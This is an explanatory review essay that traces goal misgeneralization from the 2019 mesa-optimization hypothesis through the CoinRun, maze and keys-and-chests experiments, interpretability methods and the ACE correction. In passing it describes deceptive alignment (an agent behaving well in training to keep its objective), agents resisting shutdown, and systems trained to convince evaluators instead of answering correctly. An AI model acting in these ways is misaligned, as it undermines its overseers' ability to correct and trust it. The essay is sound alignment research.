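# Goal misgeneralization: from hypothesis to behavioural demonstration to internal mechanism

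## What goal misgeneralization is and how it can be studied

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine-learning agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what its designers trained it for. Researchers have studied it mostly in agents that learn simple video games by trial and error. Work from 2020 and 2021 calls it "objective robustness failure"; the present name replaced that term in 2022.

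The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right, past enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall. Then they put the coin somewhere else. The agent still ran and jumped well, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still use this agent to explain the failure to policymakers in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

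In the usual vocabulary, reaching the coin is the intended objective, what the training reward was given for. Going to the right-hand end is the behavioural objective, the goal an observer would infer from what the agent does. It is also a proxy, because it coincided with the reward during training but not later.

### How such an agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. In CoinRun, the reward is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action given what it sees, and training adjusts the policy over millions of steps to increase the reward per episode. More exactly, the aim is to increase the average of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards and γ is a number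 just below 1, so that a later reward counts a little less than an earlier one.

The policy receives the picture on the screen as input, but not the reward. The reward shapes the policy during training, and afterwards the policy runs without it, so whether the trained agent pursues coins depends on what it learned in training.

An agent that trains on only a few levels can memorise them. To prevent this, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. In each game, a program generates the levels and varies their layout and objects. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they played unseen levels about as well as familiar ones. The training distribution is the range of levels that the program can produce during training, and the test distribution is the range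 that it can produce for the test. Procgen's ordinary tests use new levels from the same program. Langosco and colleagues changed the program so that the coin could lie anywhere, which put their agent out of distribution. Training on varied layouts had taught the agent to run and jump, but not to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, because every training level put the coin at the end.

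The policy is a neural network that begins with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a number at each position, which is higher where that patch of the image resembles the pattern in the weights. The numbers a network computes for a given input are called its activations. The activations from one filter form a grid, called a channel, whose positions correspond to positions in the image. Each layer has many channels, and the next layer applies its own filters to them. Because channels keep the layout of the image, if a channel is high wherever there is a coin, a researcher can plot it and see a bright spot at the coin's position.

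After the convolutional layers, the network splits into two outputs, the actor and the critic. The actor is the policy, and gives a probability for each possible action. The critic gives a single number, an estimate of the reward still to come. During training, actions that turn out better than the critic predicted become more probable. After training, the actor can play without the critic. In the CoinRun agent, both outputs use the same convolutional layers, but the positions to which the critic assigns high value may not be the ones the actor goes to.

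### Failures that resemble it

An agent can fail outside training because it is incompetent there, rather than because it learned the wrong goal. This is a capability failure. Cobbe and colleagues produced a clear case when they trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the levels then came in random order, the agents could not play them, because they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

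In other cases the training works as it should, but the designers reward the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

The three failures differ in whether the agent still acts skilfully in the new setting and whether it still collects the reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a badly specified reward continues to score highly, though its designers dislike the result. An agent whose goal has misgeneralized acts skilfully but scores badly, while an agent whose capabilities have failed scores badly because it no longer acts skilfully.

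The boundaries are less clear than this, because there is some dispute about whether the CoinRun reward was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that it was, since the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces goal misgeneralization to a specification that is incomplete rather than wrong, since several goals fit it on the training data but differ elsewhere. I think the two views are compatible.

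The reward function gives the right number in every situation, but the function and the training levels together don't single out one goal. Calling this under-specification could be confusing, because *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists under-specification as a cause of bad rewards, which are a separate failure from goal misgeneralization. The paper adds that both failures can occur in the same system.

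The distinction between goal misgeneralization and capability failure can also be unclear outside games. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) observes that in real-world settings a wrong goal may often lead to capability failure, which makes it hard to say which came first.

The distinction still matters in practice, because fixing one failure can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with an agent that plans using two learned models, one of how the world responds to actions and one of which outcomes are good. Improving the first model should make the agent more competent in new settings, but if the second is biased, the improvement also makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcomes.

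### What argument, behaviour and internal evidence can show

An argument can show that goal misgeneralization is possible without any training experiment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a short proof, which is easiest to follow using the coin example. The two goals are reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Suppose that in every training situation the best policies for one goal are exactly the best policies for the other, but that in some situation outside training, every policy that is best for reaching the end does very badly at reaching the coin. An agent that is good at reaching the end of the level everywhere will then behave perfectly in training by the standard of the coin. A training process that guarantees only a capable agent with perfect training behaviour may therefore produce this agent, which misses the coin when the coin is moved.

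The proof shows that a correct reward and a perfect training record do not guarantee the right goal, but it does not show how likely the failure is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, a tendency known as inductive bias, and the proof does not rule out that they favour the intended goal every time. An argument that the failure is likely therefore needs a further premise about inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy may be easier to learn than the real goal because it depends on simpler features or yields reward more often. This is a claim about how networks learn, and only experiments can settle it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rates the chance that goal misgeneralization leads to undesirable long-horizon goals as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

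A behavioural test shows that the failure happens, at least in the network tested. The CoinRun result rules out a general loss of skill, since an agent that could no longer play would die or get stuck. It also rules out a badly specified reward, since an agent exploiting one would still collect its 10 points. But it doesn't show which wrong goal the agent has. "Go right" and "go to the far wall" would produce the same run through an ordinary level. Langosco and colleagues built a test that can separate them, with a wall that the agent could pass through, but each test eliminates only the alternative goals that somebody thought of. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, provided that the agent acts optimally, generalizes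 perfectly and sees everything, and that the experimenter can design its environments at will. They doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions, and the CoinRun agent plainly does not generalize perfectly.

A more troublesome rival explanation is that the agent may fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. It would then behave just like an agent that recognises the coin and runs past it. Experiments by Arghal and colleagues suggest that this concern is serious. They had a language model navigate a grid towards a goal square, and used its activations to reconstruct a rough map of where the model placed itself and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed map. Many of the apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have come from the model's inaccurate map of the grid.

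The network may also contain nothing that should be called a goal. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that two models with identical behaviour can carry out radically different computations. The CoinRun agent might represent a destination, or it might just have reflexes for jumping over things and pressing right. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for actions that serve an internal objective.

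*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* considers the argument that the internal mechanism hardly matters, because a capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes. That seems right for harm that has already happened but is less convincing for prediction, since an agent that represents a goal and one that follows learned reflexes will behave differently in some level nobody has tried yet. The field is also weak at prediction. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still poses the research question of how to predict an agent's out-of-distribution behaviour from its training history.

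In an internal study, researchers try to find out what in the network produces the behaviour. They often start by looking for a correlation, either by finding a channel whose activations follow the coin or by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the coin's position from the activations. If the coin is always next to the end wall, a channel that follows the wall will appear to follow the coin, so researchers have to check levels where the two are apart.

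If the correlation survives, it shows that information about the coin is present in the network. This counts against the idea that the network loses that information while processing its input, but it does not show that the network uses it. The raw pixels also contain the coin's position, whether or not the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that information can be decodable without affecting the output, and can affect the output without being easily decodable, in image networks that count objects. Late in the network, probes could read the count accurately from activations that no longer had any effect on the answer. In the middle layers, swapping activations changed the answer even though probes recovered little from them. Similarly, Arghal and colleagues' probes identified the goal square with a recall of 83 to 99%, but in preliminary tests the model's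 choice of moves shifted only when they replaced activations in all layers at once.

An internal finding therefore needs an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations and watches what the agent does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an activation correlates with a behaviour, the activation may drive the behaviour, or something earlier in the network may drive both. Researchers can tell these cases apart with a controlled change, but not by observation alone. Another method is to delete the information and measure how much performance drops. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that earlier work of this kind found no necessary connection between how well a probe reads a property and how much the task depends on it.

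A successful intervention shows that changing one part of the network alters behaviour under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues warn that this does not show that the part is *the* mechanism, since other parts might produce the same effect. Barez and colleagues likewise treat a change in behaviour as much weaker evidence than a precise identification of the mechanism behind it.

A further difficulty in studying goal misgeneralization is that an intervention can correct the agent's behaviour without explaining the error. If a researcher strengthened a coin-following channel and the agent turned back for the coin, the experiment would show that information about the coin can steer the agent, but not why the agent ran past the coin without that help. To explain the error, someone has to find what sends the agent to the right-hand end, remove it, and see whether the agent stops going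 there.

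## 2016 to 2019: the hypothesis and the first proposed experiments

The idea that training could produce a skilled agent with the wrong goal predates the CoinRun experiment and grew out of an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, but people generally do not care how common their genes become. They care about food, company and sex, which tended to lead to surviving children in ancestral conditions. Some people now choose not to have children. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an early essay on the subject, asks why natural selection gave humans any motive besides genetic fitness, since human brains can work out how an adaptation leads to reproductive success.

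By about 2016, writers on AI safety were applying the analogy to machines under the name "optimization daemons". LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a message Wei Dai posted on 31 December 2003, and gives 2016 as the probable date of the article explaining the term on the website Arbital. According to Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, enough optimization pressure on a system can turn it into an optimizer whose goals match the original target only while conditions stay the same. The article lists some precautions, such as optimizing only systems too limited to contain a daemon, like a three-layer network with no recurrence and fewer than a trillion neurons. It offers no way to check whether a larger network contains a daemon.

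Jan Leike and colleagues came closer to something measurable in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They proposed learning a reward function from human feedback and training an agent on it, and noted that the agent might behave badly even if the learned reward were correct. They described this mismatch using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that an agent's behaviour would maximize. The "reward-result gap" is the difference between the reward the agent trained on and the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its policy. For the CoinRun agent, the training reward is 10 points for the coin, and the recovered reward would be something like points for reaching the right-hand end.

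The reward-result gap has many possible causes, including too infrequent rewards, stalled training, too little exploration and a change in conditions. An agent that never learned to play CoinRun would also have this gap, so the concept does not distinguish incompetence from a wrong goal.

### Base objective, mesa-objective and behavioural objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, focus on one cause of the gap. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible network weights. They call it the base optimizer and its objective the base objective. In CoinRun, the base objective is reaching the coin.

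Training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta". The criterion it uses to choose its actions is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but nobody writes the mesa-objective. It is whatever training happened to find that gave good results. The paper expresses the relationship as one maximization inside another:

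θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, π_θ for the policy of a network with those weights, and E for an average. The network's policy is the one that scores best on its own objective, O_mesa. Training selects the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective, O_base. Since O_mesa affects the training score only through the policy, training cannot distinguish two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour on the training data. The formula idealizes the network as pursuing its mesa-objective perfectly.

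The behavioural objective is the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from a system's behaviour. Every system has one, even a bottle cap, though the cap's may be as uninformative as "1 for doing what it does, 0 for anything else". A bottle cap has no mesa-objective, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. Whether a network has a mesa-objective depends on its internal computation, and Hubinger and colleagues say explicitly that input-output behaviour does not settle this.

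*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines inner alignment as the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and outer alignment as the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want.

### When a trained network would search

A network can often do well without search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce an optimizer. Chess is harder to reduce to rules, and the best chess systems of 2019 relied on hand-coded tree search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without it would plausibly have to learn something like tree search.

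They support the general point with a toy model. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Suppose that an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and that training has P bits to spend. It spends f(x) of them on building a network that can do x bits of search whenever it runs, and spreads the rest over the N situations. The optimization that each situation receives is then

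(P − f(x))/N + x

The x is not divided by N because the network can apply its whole search to whichever situation it is in. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N, so the best amount of search is the point where one more bit of it would require N bits of training. In an invented example with f(x) = x² and P = 100, the best value of x is 1 when there are 2 kinds of situation and 5 when there are 10. Search becomes more worthwhile as the environment becomes more varied. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, and they do not estimate f for any real training method.

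A bias towards simplicity could have the same effect as variety. A list of every turn in a long maze is longer than a general procedure for solving mazes, so a training method that strongly favours short programs might find the general procedure even from a single maze. A penalty on running time would instead favour ready-made heuristics, which are faster than search. Training might also fail to reach a search algorithm at all, because gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance.

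### Ways to be aligned only in training

A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in all other conditions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, the agent might reliably find its way to either.

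In proxy alignment, the most common case they discuss, the mesa-objective is a proxy that correlates with the reward in training. Pursuing the proxy may produce the reward. For example, a robot that maximizes how often it sweeps a dusty floor will keep the floor clean in training, but will scatter the dust and sweep again if it later gets the chance. Earning the reward may also be a means to the proxy. A robot that maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust, but will switch to vacuuming soil out of a potted plant once it discovers that it can.

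Approximate alignment arises because the network has to represent the objective and may not be able to do so exactly. A cleaning robot's version of "clean", for example, might leave out some kinds of dirt.

In suboptimality alignment, an agent has the wrong objective but behaves as intended because it makes a mistake. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that aims to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it collects is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists, and then stops.

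"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives most space to deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer scores well in training to keep its own objective from being changed. In its example, an agent moves around a small grid, where the base objective is to reach corner A and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B. The agent plays five episodes, and training can modify it only after the first two. If it goes to B at once, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it can go to B in the remaining three. This strategy requires an agent whose objective extends beyond the current episode, and who knows that it is being selected and expects the selection to end. A small game-playing network has no obvious way to meet those conditions, and the experiments proposed later in 2019 were about proxies.

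### Why training might favour a proxy

The simplest reason a mesa-optimizer might be pseudo-aligned is that the training data may not single out one objective. Hubinger and colleagues argue that many objectives can be indistinguishable from the base objective on that data, so most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned. This counting argument leaves out inductive bias. The number of proxies that fit the data matters little if the training method nearly always finds the base objective first.

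Even informative data may not determine which goal an agent learns. In another of the paper's examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the agent's reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not from the button. But an agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so training, which depends only on their behaviour, can't distinguish them.

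Hubinger and colleagues therefore need reasons to think that training favours proxies. One reason is that a proxy reduces the computation needed each time the network runs. A network that pursued only the base objective would have to work out, on every run, which intermediate things lead to it. Training can do this in advance by building those things into the mesa-objective. This also suggests an answer to the question about human motives. A child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to infer that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who feels pain and wants to avoid it can respond much more quickly.

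A proxy may also be simpler to represent, especially if it is close to the network's input. Redness is directly visible in an image, whereas detecting a door may take several steps. The network may also learn to pursue a proxy first, because this only requires modelling how its actions affect the proxy, while pursuing the base objective may also require modelling how the proxy affects that objective. Since gradient descent improves one piece at a time given the pieces already there, Hubinger and colleagues expect an agent to become good at pursuing proxies before it becomes robustly aligned, if it ever does.

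More varied training could correct this if it included situations that penalize every proxy easier to reach than the base objective. This is hard when there are many such proxies. If how easy an objective is to reach depends on its length in bits, a base objective k bits long has up to about 2^k shorter proxies, and each added bit doubles that number. A simple objective such as reaching a coin has few plausible proxies, so a designer can deal with them by hand.

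The evolution analogy offers only limited support for the hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny, and offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof. They also note that natural selection acts on DNA, which determines the brain only indirectly, while machine-learning methods adjust a network's weights directly. Early humans could not have learned about DNA by observation, so caring about it would have required an inborn model of it, whereas a game-playing agent can see the coin on the screen the whole time.

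### The argument and its untested premises

Laid out step by step, the argument of *Risks from Learned Optimization* runs as follows:

1. Training selects a network for what it does on the training data and not for the objective behind what it does. This is a description of the method and needs no experiment.
2. More than one objective leads to the same behaviour on the training data. Anyone can build an environment where this holds. How often it holds in environments that nobody built for the purpose is an empirical question.
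3. On some tasks, training produces a network that searches for actions using an objective of its own. In 2019 this was untested for ordinary training. The nearest evidence came from researchers who reported networks that had learned to run a learning procedure of their own.
4. Among the objectives that fit the training data, training tends to reach a proxy. This was untested.
5. The network's skill carries over to conditions where the proxy and the base objective come apart. This was also untested for networks of the kind in question.
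6. Some trained networks will therefore pursue a proxy skilfully, at the expense of the base objective, once conditions change.

Hubinger and colleagues called their work "still only speculative". They offered theoretical considerations instead of examples because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also doubted that anyone could check for it, since there was no precise general definition of an optimizer and researchers could see little of what happened inside a network.

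### Robust skills and robust goals

The final step of the argument involves two things that can carry over to new conditions, the skill and the goal. Mikulik (2019) drew them as separate axes in *2-D Robustness*. Mikulik also co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and the short note came out of the same collaboration.

The usual way to measure robustness is to compare an agent's score in training conditions with its score in new ones. The resulting single number can be equally bad whether the agent's capabilities fail or its goal misgeneralizes. In Mikulik's account, if an agent has the wrong goal, its designers may prefer that it become confused in unfamiliar situations, because a sufficiently capable agent that stays competent might, for example, resist being shut down.

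Mikulik concedes that nobody had an obvious way to measure the two axes. William_S, a commenter on the note, suggested measuring skill by using inverse reinforcement learning to infer what the agent was pursuing in the new setting, training a fresh agent on that inferred reward, and counting the training steps it took to do equally well. But this method has to separate goal from skill before it can measure skill, and behaviour does not in general determine a unique reward function, as Hubinger and colleagues point out. An agent that sets out for a coin and blunders into a wall can follow the same path as one that was heading for the wall. Researchers have to add assumptions or, better, design a test in which reaching the wrong goal takes so much skill that nobody would attribute the result to blundering.

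### Two experiments on paper

Later in 2019, Hubinger proposed a test of this kind. Researchers would train an agent to reach the end of small mazes, with a green arrow marking the end. They would then put it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. If the agent could not find its way around, its capabilities would have failed to generalize. If it went to the end, it would have learned the intended objective. If it competently found its way to the arrow instead, that would confirm the hypothesis.

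Hubinger's proposal asked for a fairly natural environment with many proxies that were hard to tell apart in training, but obvious enough that researchers could design tests to separate them. This was meant to avoid a trivial demonstration, since it is not very surprising for an agent to learn the wrong goal when an experimenter has built two goals to be identical in training. Hubinger predicted that agents would learn proxies that were easier to pursue and simpler to specify in terms of the agent's input. Hubinger also expected proxies that cause the reward, like sweeping, to show up in experiments before proxies that the reward helps achieve, like dust in the vacuum cleaner, because the latter require an agent that plans further ahead.

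The maze test has two weaknesses. It enlarges the maze and moves the arrow at the same time, so an agent that got lost in the larger maze would reveal nothing about its goal. The test also does not show which goal is the proxy. An experimenter who wanted the agent to find arrows could have used the same training mazes and regarded the end of the maze as the proxy. The agent's behaviour is an error only relative to the reward function the experimenter had in mind.

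A few days after Hubinger first called for experiments, Matthew Barnett proposed a game of keys and chests that avoids this ambiguity. The agent moves around a grid with walls. It picks up any key it walks over, and if it walks onto a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and both disappear. Only opening a chest earns a reward, so keys are useful only for opening chests. In training there are many chests and few keys, so an agent that simply goes from key to key will run into chests on the way and do well. In the test there are many keys and few chests, so going from key to key wastes time.

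Barnett would consider the hypothesis confirmed if the agent moved around a maze much larger than those in training and collected plenty of keys, showing that it had kept its skills, but opened few or no chests. Barnett suggested comparing it with two hand-programmed agents, one that collected keys optimally and one that opened chests optimally. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, that would be good evidence that it had learned the proxy.

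The comparison matters because the outcome could easily be mixed. The agent has to pick up keys to get any reward, and an agent that collected too many but still went after chests would have learned something between the two goals. The result might also depend on what the agent can see. An agent that sees the whole board could learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which would still work in the test. If it sees only the squares around it, picking up every visible key makes sense in training, and it would keep doing so when keys became common.

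### The wrong goal and the internal search

Neither experiment could confirm the whole hypothesis. Barnett soon pointed out that an agent could collect keys without searching for anything. It could follow the wall until it saw a key and then walk towards it, which a simple network with no memory can learn to do. Such an agent would have the wrong behavioural objective but no mesa-objective.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* claimed both that a trained agent may competently pursue a goal that differs from the reward, and that it does so by searching for actions that score well on an objective it represents internally. The first claim can be true without the second, since the argument above still holds if the agent's skill comes from good heuristics instead of search. Mikulik admitted to using "mesa-optimiser" mostly for an agent with goals that differ from its reward, although the term strictly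 implies an optimizer.

In January 2020 Barnett developed the objection in *Malign generalization without internal search*, with an example based on a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The landing pad is always red in training, but it is defined by the flags on either side. The agent learns a few rules that set its thrusters according to whether the red ground is to its left, to its right or directly below. Given a blue pad and a red crater, it will make a controlled landing in the crater. Barnett argued that a far more capable agent could have the same structure, with a list of rules that called complicated subroutines. Some of the subroutines might search, but the error would be in the rules that selected them.

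Hubinger replied in the comments that simple cases like this were possible, but that an agent would probably need real optimization to become capable enough to be dangerous. Hubinger was unsure about this, and also thought that an agent following such rules could count as an optimizer whose objective changed from case to case. Barnett answered that anyone can invent an objective for any system after the fact, and that such a description is useful only if it helps explain how the system works. The disagreement matters in practice because a researcher might be able to find and read a goal that a network represents, but if the network contains only rules like the lander's, a method that looks for a goal will find nothing or something that does not control the agent.

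The first experiments did not have to settle this, because Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which announced the first explicit demonstrations in 2021, left search out of its definition of the failure.

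## From 2021: game-playing agents that go skilfully to the wrong place

The demonstrations Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey announced in 2021 were an early version of the paper Langosco and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. The paper tests agents in four environments. Two, Hubinger's maze and Barnett's game of keys and chests, follow the 2019 proposals. The other two are CoinRun and a second maze, where the agent must choose between coloured objects.

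All four are variations on games from Cobbe and colleagues' Procgen suite. The standard training run covered 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The network chose each action from the current image alone, so a coin that had left the screen could no longer affect its actions.

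In each environment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on one arrangement of objects and tested it on another without further training. They report that the behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's initial weights.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

The CoinRun agent trained on the standard benchmark, which puts the coin at the end of every level, so the goal was ambiguous without any changes to the training levels. In the test, the agent played new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place, and got the coin only when it happened to run into it on the way to the end.

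In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues also report causing a capability failure in the same game by changing the contrast of the images the agent received. New levels and a moved coin did not cause one, since the agent still got past the obstacles.

Two premises held in CoinRun that *Risks from Learned Optimization* had left untested in 2019. Training taught the agent a proxy, and the agent's skill carried over to levels where the proxy and the reward separated. The researchers also put Mikulik's two axes into practice by counting the runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it missed the coin and reached the end. A low score alone would not have distinguished these failures. Whether the network chooses its actions by search remained untested.

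The 2021 version suggests that training favoured the proxy because going to the end takes simpler actions. The agent only has to move as far right as it can, while going to the coin means responding to something in the image. But the experiment does not show whether the agent recognized the moved coin at all, as the introduction to the 2022 paper acknowledges.

### Coins collected by accident

A CoinRun level is a strip that the agent crosses from left to right, so an agent with no interest in coins will still run into many of them. A score of 50 or 60% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an indifferent agent would score. To find out, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their standard agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than an agent would miss an invisible one. Seeing the coin apparently made a small difference, but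 the comparison does not show whether the coin slightly attracted the agent or changed its path in some other way.

An independent replication found that the coin had even less influence. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained CoinRun agents with a different algorithm and a network with memory, using ten seeds. The agents' average reward over 1,000 episodes was nearly identical whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that they got coins only by accident. The replication also makes it unlikely that the failure depends on PPO or on a lack of memory.

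Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, ran a larger test with a cruder baseline. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, as in the original experiment, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. An untrained baseline agent, which chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, got the coin 55.50% of the time. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, describes this baseline as performing random actions, but it does so well because all of its actions go right.

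With that many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the standard agent did better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. Their baseline cannot test this explanation because the two agents differ in skill as well as in any tendency to seek coins. Making the coin invisible is a better control because researchers can test the same trained agent and change only its visual input.

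Armstrong and colleagues also examined individual levels. In one, the standard agent passed the coin, reached the right-hand wall and jumped up and down indefinitely, with the coin still on the screen behind it. An agent that was pursuing the coin and recognized it would have turned round. Armstrong and colleagues say their scores differ considerably from those in the original paper. They attribute this to a different baseline, and say that one of the original authors considered their scoring reasonable.

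### Random coins in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues then asked how much variety in training was needed to prevent the failure. They trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in 0 to 20% of levels, then tested each agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly. Random placement in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and more randomization reduced it further.

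The incentive behind this change was small. An agent that ran to the end of every level would still have collected every coin in the other 98%, so it would have lost at most 2% of its reward by ignoring the coin. In practice it would have lost even less, because it would have hit many of the randomly placed coins by accident. Even if training favours the right-hand end, it evidently does not take overwhelming evidence to change the outcome.

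The experiment also shows that a network of this kind can learn to recognize a coin anywhere in a level and go to it. The ordinary agent's failure was therefore not due to a limit of the architecture.

Shah and colleagues placed every coin at random within the last part of the level, rather than scattering a few coins over whole levels. When that part was the final 20%, the trained agents went on to collect coins anywhere, even near the start of a level, where they had never seen one during training.

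Both remedies require someone to know what to vary. In CoinRun, the missing variation is easy to spot, but it may not be when the objective has many plausible proxies.

### An agent that considers two rewards

Armstrong and colleagues, who work with the company Aligned AI, tried to correct the agent without rewarding it on levels with a moved coin. Their method is called ACE, for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". Their agent first trained on the ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and stored what it saw during the first 50 steps. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

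One approach used a "prudent" agent that maximized the average of the two candidate rewards, and it got the coin in 65.42% of the test levels. In the other approach, a person saw two images, each of a situation that one of the candidates scored highly, and picked the right one. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward. It got the coin in 71.70% of levels, and it went back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had jumped against the wall.

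These figures are hard to compare with those of the standard agent, because it never saw the new kind of level before its test. The better of the two ACE agents also relied on a person to choose between two reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues say it used no new reward information in the new levels, but that choice is information about the reward, even if only one bit. The prudent agent gives a cleaner comparison, and it still did almost 10 points better than the baseline.

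The paper's full title includes the phrase "solving" goal misgeneralization, but the agent misses more than a quarter of the coins. Since the paper does not separate deaths from missed coins, some of these failures may be due to a lack of skill. The algorithm is proprietary, and Kahn reports that a patent was pending, so other researchers could not easily check how it arrived at the two candidates. According to Kahn, Armstrong saw good progress with only half as many unlabelled levels and wanted eventually to need none.

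The two candidate goals are relevant to why agents fail. A system that keeps both open can ask which one is meant, whereas standard training produces a single policy and gives no sign that there was an alternative.

### Cheese in the corner

In the ordinary Procgen maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese that may be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the cheese was always in the top-right corner, then tested it on the ordinary game. The agent went to the corner and ignored the cheese.

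Unlike Hubinger's proposed test, this one moved the goal without also enlarging the maze. The mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two squares, and an agent that pressed only up and right would soon get stuck in a dead end. Reaching the corner therefore takes navigation, which rules out the possibility that the agent was heading for the cheese and ended up in the corner by mistake.

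This experiment is more contrived than CoinRun, because the researchers removed the variation that would have taught the agent about cheese. Hubinger had wanted to avoid demonstrations of this kind, and a graded version partly answers that concern. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the cheese at a random position inside a region in the top-right corner, and increased the region's size from 1 to 16 from one agent to the next. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which describes the same networks, explains that the size is the length of a side. A region of size 5 therefore covers 25 squares of the 25-by-25 grid.

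As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising. Mini and colleagues report that networks trained with regions of size 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 block of squares, while those trained with larger regions sometimes did.

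In these training runs, the cheese was no longer always in the corner square. With a region of size 5, an agent that went to that square and stayed there would have missed the cheese in most levels. The agent therefore had to learn something about cheese, but it remained attracted to the corner. This is probably because a policy of heading for the corner and then looking for cheese loses almost no reward when the cheese is always nearby, so training does little to change it.

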